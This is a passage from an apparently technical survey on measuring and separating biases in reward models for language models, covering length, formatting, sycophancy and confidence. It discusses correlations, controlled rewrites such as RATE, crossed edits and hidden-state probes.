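The accuracy figures from that experiment also show a weakness in the flip rate as a measure. After ordinary training, the reward model was 79.8% accurate on the original pairs and 60.0% on the rewritten ones. After the debiasing, those figures were 77.2% and 83.7%. Adding a supposedly irrelevant feature now made the task easier, probably because the superficial quality tests always add the feature to the worse response, so a reward model can do well by treating it as a sign of a bad answer. A low flip rate therefore doesn't show whether a reward model ignores a feature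 or penalizes it. This matters especially for withheld tests, because a reward model that has learned to penalize emphatic, decorated text in general would pass many of them.

### Comparing the list with its own scores

If two entries describe the same underlying bias, reward models that are vulnerable to one should usually be vulnerable to the other. A rough test is to rank the models by their published flip rates on each bias and correlate the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. The second column of the table below leaves out the two most robust reward models, both from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

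| Pair of biases | All seven reward models | Without the two most robust | Eleven generative judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty and assertiveness | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Length and sycophancy | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Length and concreteness | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Length and beauty | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.66 |
| Assertiveness and sycophancy | 0.14 | −0.80 | 0.94 |
| Length and gender | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

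The figures for all seven reward models don't fit the usual expectations. Formatting (beauty) goes with confident wording (assertiveness) much more than with length, and assertiveness is almost unrelated to sycophancy. These figures might seem to support redrawing the families, with beauty and assertiveness in one and length, sycophancy and concreteness in another.

But the evidence is too weak for that. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and nine types of bias form 36 pairs, so a few high values could easily arise by chance. The models are also related, so they provide much less information than seven independent models would. Six of the seven derive from Llama models. Three come from the team behind RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and those three have the highest flip rates on length, sycophancy, gender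 and race.

Models also differ in general robustness, which raises every correlation. Adding the biasing features reduced the average lead of the better response by only 7% to 8% for the two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, compared with 30% to 45% for the other five. These two have low flip rates on nearly everything, so including them makes most pairs of biases look related. Without them, the correlation between length and beauty falls from 0.25 to −1. Five models are far too few to establish that the two biases are opposed, but the size of the change shows that the original 0.25 is unreliable. Among the generative judges, whose robustness varies even more, the correlation between assertiveness and sycophancy goes from near zero to 0.94.

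The last row of the table compares two biases with no obvious connection, sensitivity to a sentence about the writer's gender and a preference for long answers, yet their flip rates correlate as strongly as those of any other pair. The average correlation is 0.56 between two superficial quality biases and 0.50 between a superficial quality bias and gender or race, so the two categories are barely distinguishable in the scores. Even a reliable correlation would not establish the cause, since developers who clean their training data carefully may remove several unrelated biases at once.

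### Names from automatic searches

Lists written by hand also omit biases that nobody thought of. When Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched one reward model for new ones, they found 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics they tried. On fresh prompts, 10 of the 17 passed a strict statistical test for whether the reward model favored the feature and a language model judge did not. The candidates included a "Notes:" section in code documentation, a sentence about "what would change my view" in answers about politics, and a silent version of every suggested TikTok video. None of these has an obvious row in the table of matching names. Invented details could fit several rows, because a false quotation from an official could count as authority, concreteness or extra length.

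The search that found the preference for triple spaces also shows how arbitrary a family name can be. It started from the description "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward model's score by 0.40 points on average. It then moved to repeated words, which lowered the score by 0.76, extra spacing between words, which raised it by 0.91, and finally triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41. A family called "typographical faults" would include all four and have an average bias close to zero. A method could leave all four preferences in place and still appear unbiased on the family as a whole.

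Even a familiar bias such as formatting can vary with the prompts. On a broad mixture of prompts, the same reward model favored only one of seven formatting features, bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favored lists. A researcher who held out the bias toward lists and tested for it on the broad mixture would find almost no bias to reduce.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also needed a way to score a search by the number and variety of the biases it found. They sorted the biases from strongest to weakest and calculated

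$$\sum_i R(A_i)\left(1 - \max_{j<i}\, \langle e_i, e_j \rangle\right)$$

Here R(Aᵢ) is the strength of bias i, and eᵢ is a numerical representation of the meaning of its description. The product ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ is close to 1 when two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. A bias therefore adds almost nothing to the total if its description nearly matches that of a stronger bias, and adds its full strength if its description is unrelated to the others. This is a reasonable way to compare searches, but it compares the biases' descriptions, not their effects. If it were used to choose a withheld family, it would accept a variant of another bias whenever the new description was different enough.

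Automatic searches also give no natural stopping point for a list. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues describe a system that repeatedly proposes biases in a generative judge, tests each one, and adds those that pass to a library. New discoveries become rarer with each round, but this doesn't show that the library is nearly complete, because Lai and colleagues found more biases when they used more data or a stronger model to propose them. The number of entries thus depends partly on how hard someone has searched, and a bias may be missing from a list only because the search has not reached it yet.

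## Which features occur together in real responses

A researcher who picks a bias from a published list still needs to know how strongly its feature correlates with those the method trained on. One way to check is to measure how the features vary together in unedited responses. In the linear case worked out earlier, a higher correlation makes a larger share of the improvement on the held-out bias illusory.

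### Length and detail

People tend to choose longer responses, though the tendency is modest. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined 14 public preference datasets and found that the chosen responses were generally longer than the rejected ones. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model labeled pairs using the rule "prefer the longer response." Its labels matched 57.1% of human choices in the Chatbot Arena dataset and 57.7% in PRISM.

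Hu and colleagues doubted that length itself explains the preference. They proposed that the quality an evaluator sees in a response z to a prompt x has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

D is desirability, the probability that the evaluator accepts the response. It covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and by definition does not depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the response, measured as conditional entropy. It usually rises with length. Adding D and H is an assumption, which was tested by changing one at a time.

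The tests used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions for comparing chatbots. GPT-4 wrote the baseline answers and judged each comparison, so a win rate of 50% means parity with the baseline. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues kept information mass roughly constant and varied desirability. Answers repeated three times were longer but had no added information, and their win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost to the baseline. In the other experiment, they asked for concise or detailed answers without asking for any change in desirability. The concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed ones 65.8%. Human evaluators gave similar figures, 10.8% and 61.6%.

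Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the same instructions within five word limits:

| Word limit | Average words | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The averages for words and information mass correlate at 0.94 across the five rows. Individual answers would correlate less, since averaging removes their differences, but the entanglement is strong, though incomplete. Each row adds less information than the one before, and the win rate drops in the last row while length and information are still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lower desirability, for example because answers become less consistent.

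They also found that ten common reward models all scored GPT-4's detailed answers highest on average and its concise answers lowest. A preference for length would produce this pattern, and so would a preference for information. The test with an answer pasted three times is some evidence that length alone does little to improve a rating, but the judge was GPT-4, not a reward model, and repetition is itself a conspicuous fault.

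Attempts to remove the correlation provide better evidence that part of it reflects real content. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) treats length as an undesirable influence on the judge and uses a regression to remove it. After this correction, the concise answers had a win rate of 35.2%, though human evaluators had preferred them only 10.8% of the time, so the regression removed most of a disadvantage that people saw. Some of that disadvantage may come from the evaluators' own length bias. But Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled a reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response.

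Information mass is a poor measure of useful detail. The answers with unrelated details had about the same information mass as ordinary ones, and they still lost. So the entanglement of length and detail involves at least three features: a response's length, the amount of information it holds, and how much of that information is relevant. A held-out family called "excessive detail" concerns responses with a lot of information and little relevance. The 0.94 correlation does not measure how often those occur.

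### Formatting and length

The best-known attempt to separate formatting from length in unedited text uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The site ranks models with a Bradley-Terry model, in which each one has a strength β. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style terms to the regression, which gives it this general form:

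$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k d_k$$

Here d_k is the difference between the two responses in one style feature (length, headings, bold type or lists). The coefficient γ_k measures how much that feature sways voters when the models are equally strong and the other listed features are the same. Adding these terms to the regression changed the ranking, and length was the dominant style factor.

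Arena, which runs the site, later added controls for emoji and sentiment, and acknowledged that positive sentiment may go along with better answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking from 2025 that controls for length, Markdown (the markup that produces headings, bold type and lists) and loading time. Adding a control can change the other coefficients. None of the controls measures organization, so the coefficient on headings may still include some of the value of good organization.

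These coefficients describe voters' choices. To describe a reward model, a researcher would have to fit the same regression to its choices, and the results could be very different.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, took a different approach and built a benchmark that adds style in steps. Its 1,327 prompts each have a correct and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. GPT-4o's answers tend to be detailed and formatted by default, so they built the set in reverse, by having GPT-4o strip the Markdown and then summarize what was left. The average lengths of the correct answers, in tokens (words or pieces of words), show how much each step changes:

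| Type of prompt | Concise | Detailed, plain | Detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Math | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

The step from concise to detailed increases length and detail together, by a factor of almost nine in chat. The Markdown step is meant to change only formatting, but it more than doubles the length of safety answers. Markup symbols are unlikely to account for all of the added length, so some of the wording probably changed.

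The design also lacks the fourth combination, a concise version with Markdown, so nobody can tell whether headings and bullets raise a short answer's score as much as a long one's.

Liu, Yao and colleagues report "hard accuracy", the average over the three comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The model with the best overall score was 74.7% accurate when both answers had the same style and 46.6% accurate on the hard comparisons. This 28-point gap reflects length, detail and formatting together. Only one of the three comparisons, which pairs a detailed correct answer in plain text with a wrong answer in Markdown, comes close to testing formatting alone. A researcher who holds out formatting bias should report that comparison separately. Models also differ in which style they prefer. SOLAR-10.7B, one of the 20 leading models, was 69.4% accurate on the hard comparisons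 but 57.5% accurate on the easy ones, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, so it apparently favored shorter or plainer text.

Even a small edit can change both length and detail. In an example from the benchmark, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version with one wrong word. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66. Liu, Yao and colleagues attribute the higher score to length, but the phrase also adds a point.

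Liu and colleagues assembled the Arena-StyleConflict test set to evaluate BiasReducer, without rewriting any responses. They started from 140,000 human comparisons and kept English, single-turn, code-free pairs with a clear human preference. From these they selected 1,000 pairs in which the rejected response was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much Markdown. The prompts and votes came from people, which makes the set more realistic than RM-Bench. But because every pair meets both the length and Markdown conditions, the set cannot separate a length bias from a formatting bias.

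The selection rule also means that someone who always picked the shorter response would be right on all 1,000 pairs. The five reward models averaged 32.8% accuracy before correction and 50.8% after BiasReducer combined several corrections. That gain could come from removing a length bias, removing a formatting bias, or introducing a new penalty on long answers. If formatting were the withheld family, an improvement on this set would therefore be almost no evidence of generalization.

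### Sycophancy and length

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether sycophantic responses are longer, using 14,375 responses by eight language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model labeled each response by whether it endorsed what the poster had done. In a separate query, the eight models had also given a one-word verdict on each post.

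The regression controlled for each model's usual response length and for the fact that some posts draw longer answers. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), or roughly 20 words. Without the control for posts, the difference was 73.3 characters. Endorsing responses were shorter on average for only six of the eight models.

The separate verdicts, by contrast, had no reliable link to response length. When a model's verdict cleared the poster, its longer response had 15.0 fewer characters, with an interval from 30.3 fewer to 0.3 more. When Lamparth and colleagues put both measures into one regression, a favorable verdict was associated with slightly longer responses (by 16.7 characters), while endorsement was still associated with much shorter ones. The two measures agreed on only 72.1% of responses, a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance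 and 1 is perfect agreement.

The endorsement label is the more relevant measure because it describes the same text as the length count. However, it depends on a language model's judgment, and the whole study is observational. Disagreement with the poster may take more words to explain, which would produce the same difference in length without any special connection between brevity and sycophancy.

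Both measures are reasonable definitions of sycophancy toward the poster, but only one is clearly related to length. A researcher therefore can't say how closely sycophancy is related to length without first specifying what counts as sycophantic.

A negative correlation also changes the error in a withheld test. If sycophantic responses are shorter, a reward for length partly cancels a reward for sycophancy. Removing the length reward then increases the measured sycophancy bias, even though the reward model's weight on sycophancy hasn't changed. A method that removes the length reward and also reduces the weight on sycophancy could therefore appear to have no effect on sycophancy.

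The sign could easily differ on other tasks. In the Reddit posts, agreeing requires little explanation, but a model that defends a user's false claim about history may have to invent several paragraphs of support. For confidence, Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes write more when they are uncertain, because they hedge and elaborate. Confident answers may therefore be shorter on hard questions, but there is no reason to expect the same on easy ones.

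### From correlation to relabeling

Correlations also depend on how researchers pool the responses. Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and the scores of five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation was 0.316 when they pooled all the answers, but only 0.103 when they compared answers to the same prompt. On school mathematics problems, the within-prompt average was 0.076, and the sign flipped for three of the five reward models, though most of the values were close to zero. Correlations between two features should likewise be measured on responses to the same prompt, and preferably on the pairs that the withheld test will use, since rewriting can introduce correlations that natural text lacks.

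Even a careful measurement of how features correlate in responses doesn't show which ones a reward model rewards. Suppose length and detail correlate at 0.8 in a set of responses. The correlation would be the same whether the reward model rewarded only length, only detail, or both. A high correlation makes relabeling likely enough to check for, but doesn't prove it, since a method might have reduced two separate biases that happen to affect the same responses. A low correlation doesn't rule relabeling out either, because the reward model may still treat the two features alike.

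Natural text also has few of the combinations needed to tell two entangled features apart. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, describe natural responses as lying on a narrow surface within the space of all combinations of content and length, where a longer response usually has different content too. The responses most useful for telling the two apart, such as a long answer with little content or a short one dense with facts, lie off that surface, so researchers generally have to write them deliberately.

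## Rewriting responses to separate entangled features

A controlled rewrite changes one feature of a finished response and leaves everything else the same. If the reward model's score then changes, that feature must be the cause. Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, as Zhou and colleagues did for JudgeBiasBench.

The language model often changes other things anyway. Reber and colleagues showed this by rewriting film reviews to change whether they begin with a vowel, which should not matter to any reward model. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing those two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers a response's score by two points.

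### Comparing rewrites with rewrites

RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues propose, avoids this error by comparing two rewrites with each other and leaving the original out:

1. Take a response and record whether it has the feature.
2. Have a language model rewrite it to the opposite value, for example from short to long.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result back to the original value.
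4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences over many responses.

In the example, the second rewrite begins with "It" again but keeps the corrected spelling, and it also scores −5.6. The estimated effect of the vowel is therefore zero, as it should be. Reber and colleagues then took reviews that began with a vowel and added typos to a growing share of their words. The more typos they added, the larger the vowel penalty appeared when they compared originals with single rewrites, but the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

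RATE can also change the estimate for a feature that people care about. In one published example, a short list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, and its shortened rewrite of the longer version scored 0.163. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a length effect of 0.040, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives 0.010. GPT-4o had tidied the spelling and layout while lengthening the list, and the tidying survived the second rewrite, so RATE's estimate excludes its effect. But the second rewrite may not have undone all of the lengthening, since its first item is still longer than the original's. That would also shrink the estimate, so a length effect measured this way is hard to interpret without the word counts of both rewrites.

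Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Typo correction meets this condition because GPT-4o corrects typos whether it is adding or removing a feature. Second, the side effects must add to the score independently of the feature. For example, tidy formatting must be worth the same in a long answer as in a short one.

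Entangled features tend to violate the assumption about direction. When GPT-4o made a sentence about popular vegetables more negative, it changed "popular choices" to "unpopular choices", altering the claim as well as the tone. In another case, it changed a degree that could provide something into one that could not. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. RATE would attribute this whole difference to sentiment, though much of it may come from the altered claim.

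Length and detail have the same problem. If a rewriter adds detail whenever it lengthens a text and removes it when it shortens the text again, the RATE estimate for length includes the reward for detail. The estimate is then a total effect, in the sense explained earlier, but a withheld test needs the direct effect.

Reber and colleagues suggest testing whether side effects cancel by changing how strongly the features correlate in the original responses and checking that the estimate stays the same. They did this with helpfulness and complexity, using 5,148 human-rated responses. As they strengthened the correlation, the naive estimate for helpfulness grew, while the RATE estimate changed much less. This test would miss the length problem, because if every longer rewrite adds the same amount of detail, the estimate is equally inflated whatever the correlation in the original data. A researcher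 would have to measure detail in both rewrites to notice the inflation.

Another check is to test a feature both by adding it to a response and by removing it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. It then tested each explanation by adding the proposed behavior to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. For one reward model, 65% of the best explainer's explanations passed the addition test, 59% passed the removal test and 48% passed both. So about a quarter of the behaviors that raised the score when added did not lower it when removed.

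He et al. compared rewrites with originals, so a rewriter that improves every response it edits would make adding a feature look more successful and removing one look less successful. Additions did succeed more often in most of their results. Some of the failures may also come from poor rewriting or poor explanations. But a developer who tested a withheld bias only by adding it would have accepted many features that fail a removal test.

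### Five biases measured with paired rewrites

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to build their tests of length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each bias, they took 100 prompts and had GPT-4o write an answer, a second version that exaggerated the feature, and a third that toned it down again. They then compared the last two versions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required knowledge of language processing research.

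They tested four reward models trained on the same preference data. On average, the models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, so they were biased toward jargon relative to people even though they chose it less than half the time. They chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time. Models and people both favored the structured version most strongly, and the models chose it 89.5% of the time.

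Several of these edits seem to have changed more than one feature. To add structure, GPT-4o was told to make the answer "more structured", which could mean adding bullets, reordering the ideas or both. The published instruction for removing structure duplicates the one for removing sycophancy, probably by mistake, so it is unclear how structure was removed. In the published vagueness example, the vague answer is broken into labeled points such as "Data Utilization", while the specific answer is in prose. Some of the preference for vagueness may therefore be a preference for formatting. An example of the length bias turns a plain sentence about exercise into one that mentions "muscular fortification" and cortisol, adding both jargon and detail.

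Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct each bias separately. They looked for training pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these edited pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Bias | Change in how often the model chose the biased version | Change in how often it disagreed with people |
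|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Only the jargon and vagueness corrections clearly brought the reward models closer to human judgments. The length correction reduced the models' preference for longer versions but barely changed their rate of disagreement with people, perhaps because it lowered the scores of useful additions as well as padding. The structure and sycophancy corrections had little bias to remove, since the models had not favored the biased versions more than people did before correction.

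Knowing how each correction affects the other four biases would help in choosing a family to withhold. Bharadwaj and colleagues report each correction's effect only on the bias it targeted, which covers five of the 25 possible combinations. Their one joint correction, trained on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, reduced the preference for longer versions by 14.9 points, almost as much as the 15.2 points from 1,000 length pairs alone. The jargon and vagueness pairs may have contributed to this reduction, or 500 length pairs may have been enough.

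### Length and detail

Fein and colleagues based the length test described earlier on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. They had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times, and sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. These averaged 171 and 184 words, so length gave little help in telling them apart. The same model then expanded the correct solution to nearly three times its length. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. (The model names combine the developer with the underlying language model, and the numbers give its size in billions of parameters.)

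| Reward model | Correct solution, original length | Correct solution, expanded | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The oldest model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones at their original lengths, but it picked the correct solution most of the time once that solution was much longer. The same change made the four newer models less accurate.

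These opposite signs affect how researchers should score a held-out test. Removing a reward for length makes detailed answers score lower, while removing a penalty on length makes them score higher, even if the reward model's treatment of detail hasn't changed. Averaging the results over all five models would partly cancel the two effects, and a large overlap between length and detail could look like none. Researchers should therefore report the direction of the trained bias for each model and measure improvement as movement toward zero.

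The test does not separate length from detail. The instruction was to explain more, go through each step thoroughly and include additional context, so the expanded solutions had both more words and more information. They may also have had more mistakes, since a small model can make errors when it elaborates, and a reward model should score them lower for those mistakes.

A better test would add the same number of words in different ways. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) uses a suitable design, though it tests a measure of dialogue progress rather than a reward model. It pads real responses to set lengths with irrelevant text, repetition of earlier points, or new and relevant information. The measure rose substantially only for the new information.

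Applied to a reward model, this design would give two comparisons. The difference in score between the original response and the repetitive version would estimate the effect of length. The difference between the repetitive and informative versions would estimate the effect of information, since both have the same number of words. However, a reward model may penalize repetition as a fault in itself, which would make the length effect look too small and the information effect too large. Mild filler, such as a restatement of the question, would probably distort the results less than a pasted paragraph.

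Neither comparison measures excessive detail, the withheld family in the earlier example. Measuring it would require another version of the response that adds accurate facts about the topic that the user did not need. If this version scored higher than a version with filler of the same length, length could not explain the reward model's preference for unneeded detail.

The vagueness edit by Bharadwaj and colleagues varies detail while holding length roughly fixed. To turn a vague answer into a specific one, GPT-4o was instructed to go deeper into the most relevant point and keep about the same length. The reward models usually scored the vague version higher. At similar lengths, they seem to have rewarded breadth over depth, which suggests that a single "detail" family could combine two features with opposite effects. The labeled points in the published example make this uncertain.

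### Formatting and organization

A researcher can separate formatting from organization with two edits, one that removes the Markdown but keeps the order of ideas, and another that scrambles the order but keeps the Markdown. Applying neither, either or both gives four versions of each response.

A short program can make most of these edits without the side effects of rewriting with a language model. To remove formatting, it deletes the symbols for headings, bold type and bullets. It should keep the heading text as ordinary sentences, because deleting it would also remove information about how the text is organized. To scramble the order, it moves whole sentences or list items without changing their wording, so the length stays the same.

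*CRoS* (2026) uses a similar scramble for another purpose. It splits a model's written reasoning at line breaks, shuffles the lines and measures how much less likely the original final answer becomes. The lines keep their content, so a large drop suggests that the answer depended on the order of the lines.

Scrambling a response to test a reward model should damage its organization without making its content wrong. Moving bullets to headings where they don't belong damages the organization, but shuffling three bullets under one heading may not, because many lists have no natural order. Shuffling the steps of a recipe makes the instructions wrong. An overview of the arguments for and against a policy is more suitable, because every sentence remains true wherever it appears. The scrambling program should also avoid sentences that begin with words such as "this" or "however", which depend on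 the sentence before.

No study appears to have crossed these two edits on a reward model. The closest work is *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which tested reward models for mathematics by deleting parts of the input. Removing the question changed the scores least, and removing every step except the final answer changed them most. In one test, a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions to each problem, and its average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the full text, 66.1% without the question and 65.5% without the first half of the steps. But deleting steps changes content and length as well as structure, and Xu and colleagues did not reorder the steps within a solution.

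Even a properly crossed test would need human judgments. Readers are worse off when ideas are out of order, so a reward model is not biased merely because it gives a scrambled response a lower score. It is biased only if it gives order more weight than readers do, or if it rewards signs of organization, such as "firstly" and "in conclusion", in a disorganized text. For formatting, the most informative comparison is between the scrambled versions with and without Markdown. If Markdown raises the score of a scrambled response as much as that of an ordered one, the reward model is rewarding the symbols themselves, whether or not they help readers follow the text.

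### Confidence and sycophancy

Fein and colleagues tested both members of this pair with fixed templates, which avoids most problems with rewriters. Their hedging test compares "The answer is" with the hedged opening quoted earlier, each followed by the same answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

The penalty for hedging also depends on the questions. When both answers were wrong, the AllenAI model scored the hedged one higher 5.6% of the time on mathematics, but 62.6% of the time on one set of general knowledge questions. The hedge also adds seven words to a very short answer. Testing a neutral opening of the same length would show whether any of the penalty comes from the extra words.

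The user-suggestion test changes the prompt but not the responses. The user adds "I think the answer is" and names a wrong option, and the reward model scores the possible answers. The rate of agreement with the user ranged from 24% to 63% across the models, and it also depends on the questions. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it was 51% on mathematics and 12% on the general knowledge questions.

All the responses in this test are equally firm, so a preference for firm wording cannot explain the results. In the hedging test, no user expresses an opinion, so agreement with the user cannot explain those results. Together, the two tests show that reward models can have either bias independently of the other.

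Across the five models, the rank correlation between hedging penalty and agreement with wrong suggestions was −0.6, so the models that penalized hedging most tended to agree with wrong suggestions least. Five models are too few to establish a negative relationship, particularly as DeBERTa was close to guessing on many questions. But these results do not support putting confidence and sycophancy in one family.

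Neither test measures how the two features combine. Crossed edits would do that, with responses such as these to a user who has stated an opinion:

| | Tentative | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | "I think that may be wrong." | "I am certain that is wrong." |
| Agrees | "I think that may be right." | "I am certain that is right." |

All four responses have six words, and none praises the user. By contrast, the sycophancy example from Bharadwaj and colleagues begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", which combines agreement, praise and emphasis. The user's opinion should be true in half of the prompts and false in the rest. If it were always false, every response that agreed would also be mistaken, and the test could not show whether the reward model was penalizing agreement or error.

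### A worked example with crossed edits

Suppose a reward model gives the four kinds of response these average scores. The numbers are invented.

| | Tentative | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Agrees | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The main effect of a feature is the average change in score when that feature changes and the other stays fixed. Agreement adds 0.6 points to a tentative response and 1.6 to a firm one. Firmness adds 0.4 points to a response that disagrees and 1.4 to one that agrees. The main effects are therefore

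$$\text{agreement} = \frac{(1.6 - 1.0) + (3.0 - 1.4)}{2} = 1.1$$

$$\text{firmness} = \frac{(1.4 - 1.0) + (3.0 - 1.6)}{2} = 0.9$$

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one feature depends on the other:

$$\text{interaction} = (3.0 - 1.4) - (1.6 - 1.0) = 1.0$$

The interaction is larger than the main effect of firmness and almost as large as that of agreement, so agreement changes the score by different amounts in firm and tentative responses. A test that compared only firm agreement with tentative disagreement would find a difference of 2.0 points but could not show how much of it came from each feature.

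Suppose a developer trains against firmness and withholds agreement for evaluation. If the training makes the reward model score firm responses as it used to score tentative ones, the effect of agreement becomes 0.6 for both kinds of response. The average effect falls from 1.1 to 0.6, a 45% reduction, although the training did nothing about agreement itself. If the training instead makes the model score tentative responses as it used to score firm ones, the average effect rises to 1.6. Both corrections remove the firmness bias completely, but the agreement bias appears to improve under the first and worsen under the second.

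This could not happen without an interaction. For example, if the average scores at the two levels of firmness were 1.0 and 1.9 for disagreement and 2.1 and 3.0 for agreement, the main effects would be the same, but agreement would add 1.1 points at both levels. Either correction would leave that difference at 1.1, so any reduction in a withheld test would need another explanation.

A large interaction is therefore a good reason to treat the pair as one family, and either train against both features or withhold both. A researcher who still wants to withhold only agreement should report its effect separately for tentative and firm responses. In the example, a correction that only lowered the scores of firm responses would leave the effect of agreement among tentative responses at 0.6, which would show that the correction had not generalized.

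Researchers should calculate the interaction from scores, not win rates. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one extra point raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73% if the two responses were level, but only from 88% to 95% if it already led by two points. So win rates can show an interaction when the scores have none. If the four averages are independent and equally noisy, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many prompts.

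A small interaction does not prove that the biases are distinct. A reward model could add fixed amounts for agreement and firmness while computing both from a single internal signal, such as enthusiasm. Training against one bias would then also reduce the other, and testing the finished reward model with crossed edits would not reveal this.

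## Whether reward models represent the biases separately

Some researchers have looked inside the models to find out whether two biases share an internal signal. As a language model reads a response, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called a hidden state. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama models behind many reward models, the list has 4,096 numbers, so each hidden state is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Many features correspond roughly to a direction in that space. For example, the hidden states of hedged answers tend to lie further along one direction than those of direct answers.

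### What directions can show

The simplest way to find a direction is a difference-of-means probe. It takes the average hidden state of responses that have a feature, subtracts the average for responses that lack it, and scales the result to length 1. To test the probe, researchers measure how far the hidden states of new responses lie along this direction and calculate the AUROC, the chance that a random response with the feature scores higher than a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC shows that the hidden state contains information about the feature, but the reward may not depend on that information.

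Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A low cosine suggests that the model can vary one feature without the other. A high cosine suggests a shared signal, but it can also arise because the examples used to find the directions mix the two features. Fein and colleagues built their length probe from the longer, more detailed mathematics solutions described earlier, so their "length" direction almost certainly reflects detail as well as length.

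Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state, and projection removes the part of the hidden state that lies along it. If either intervention changes the output, the direction has a causal effect on the output.

In a reward model with a linear output layer, simple algebra gives the effect of a projection at the last layer. The score is w·h plus a constant, where h is the hidden state and w is the list of output weights. Suppose a developer removes a direction p, and a second feature shifts the hidden state by d. The effect of that feature on the score changes as follows:

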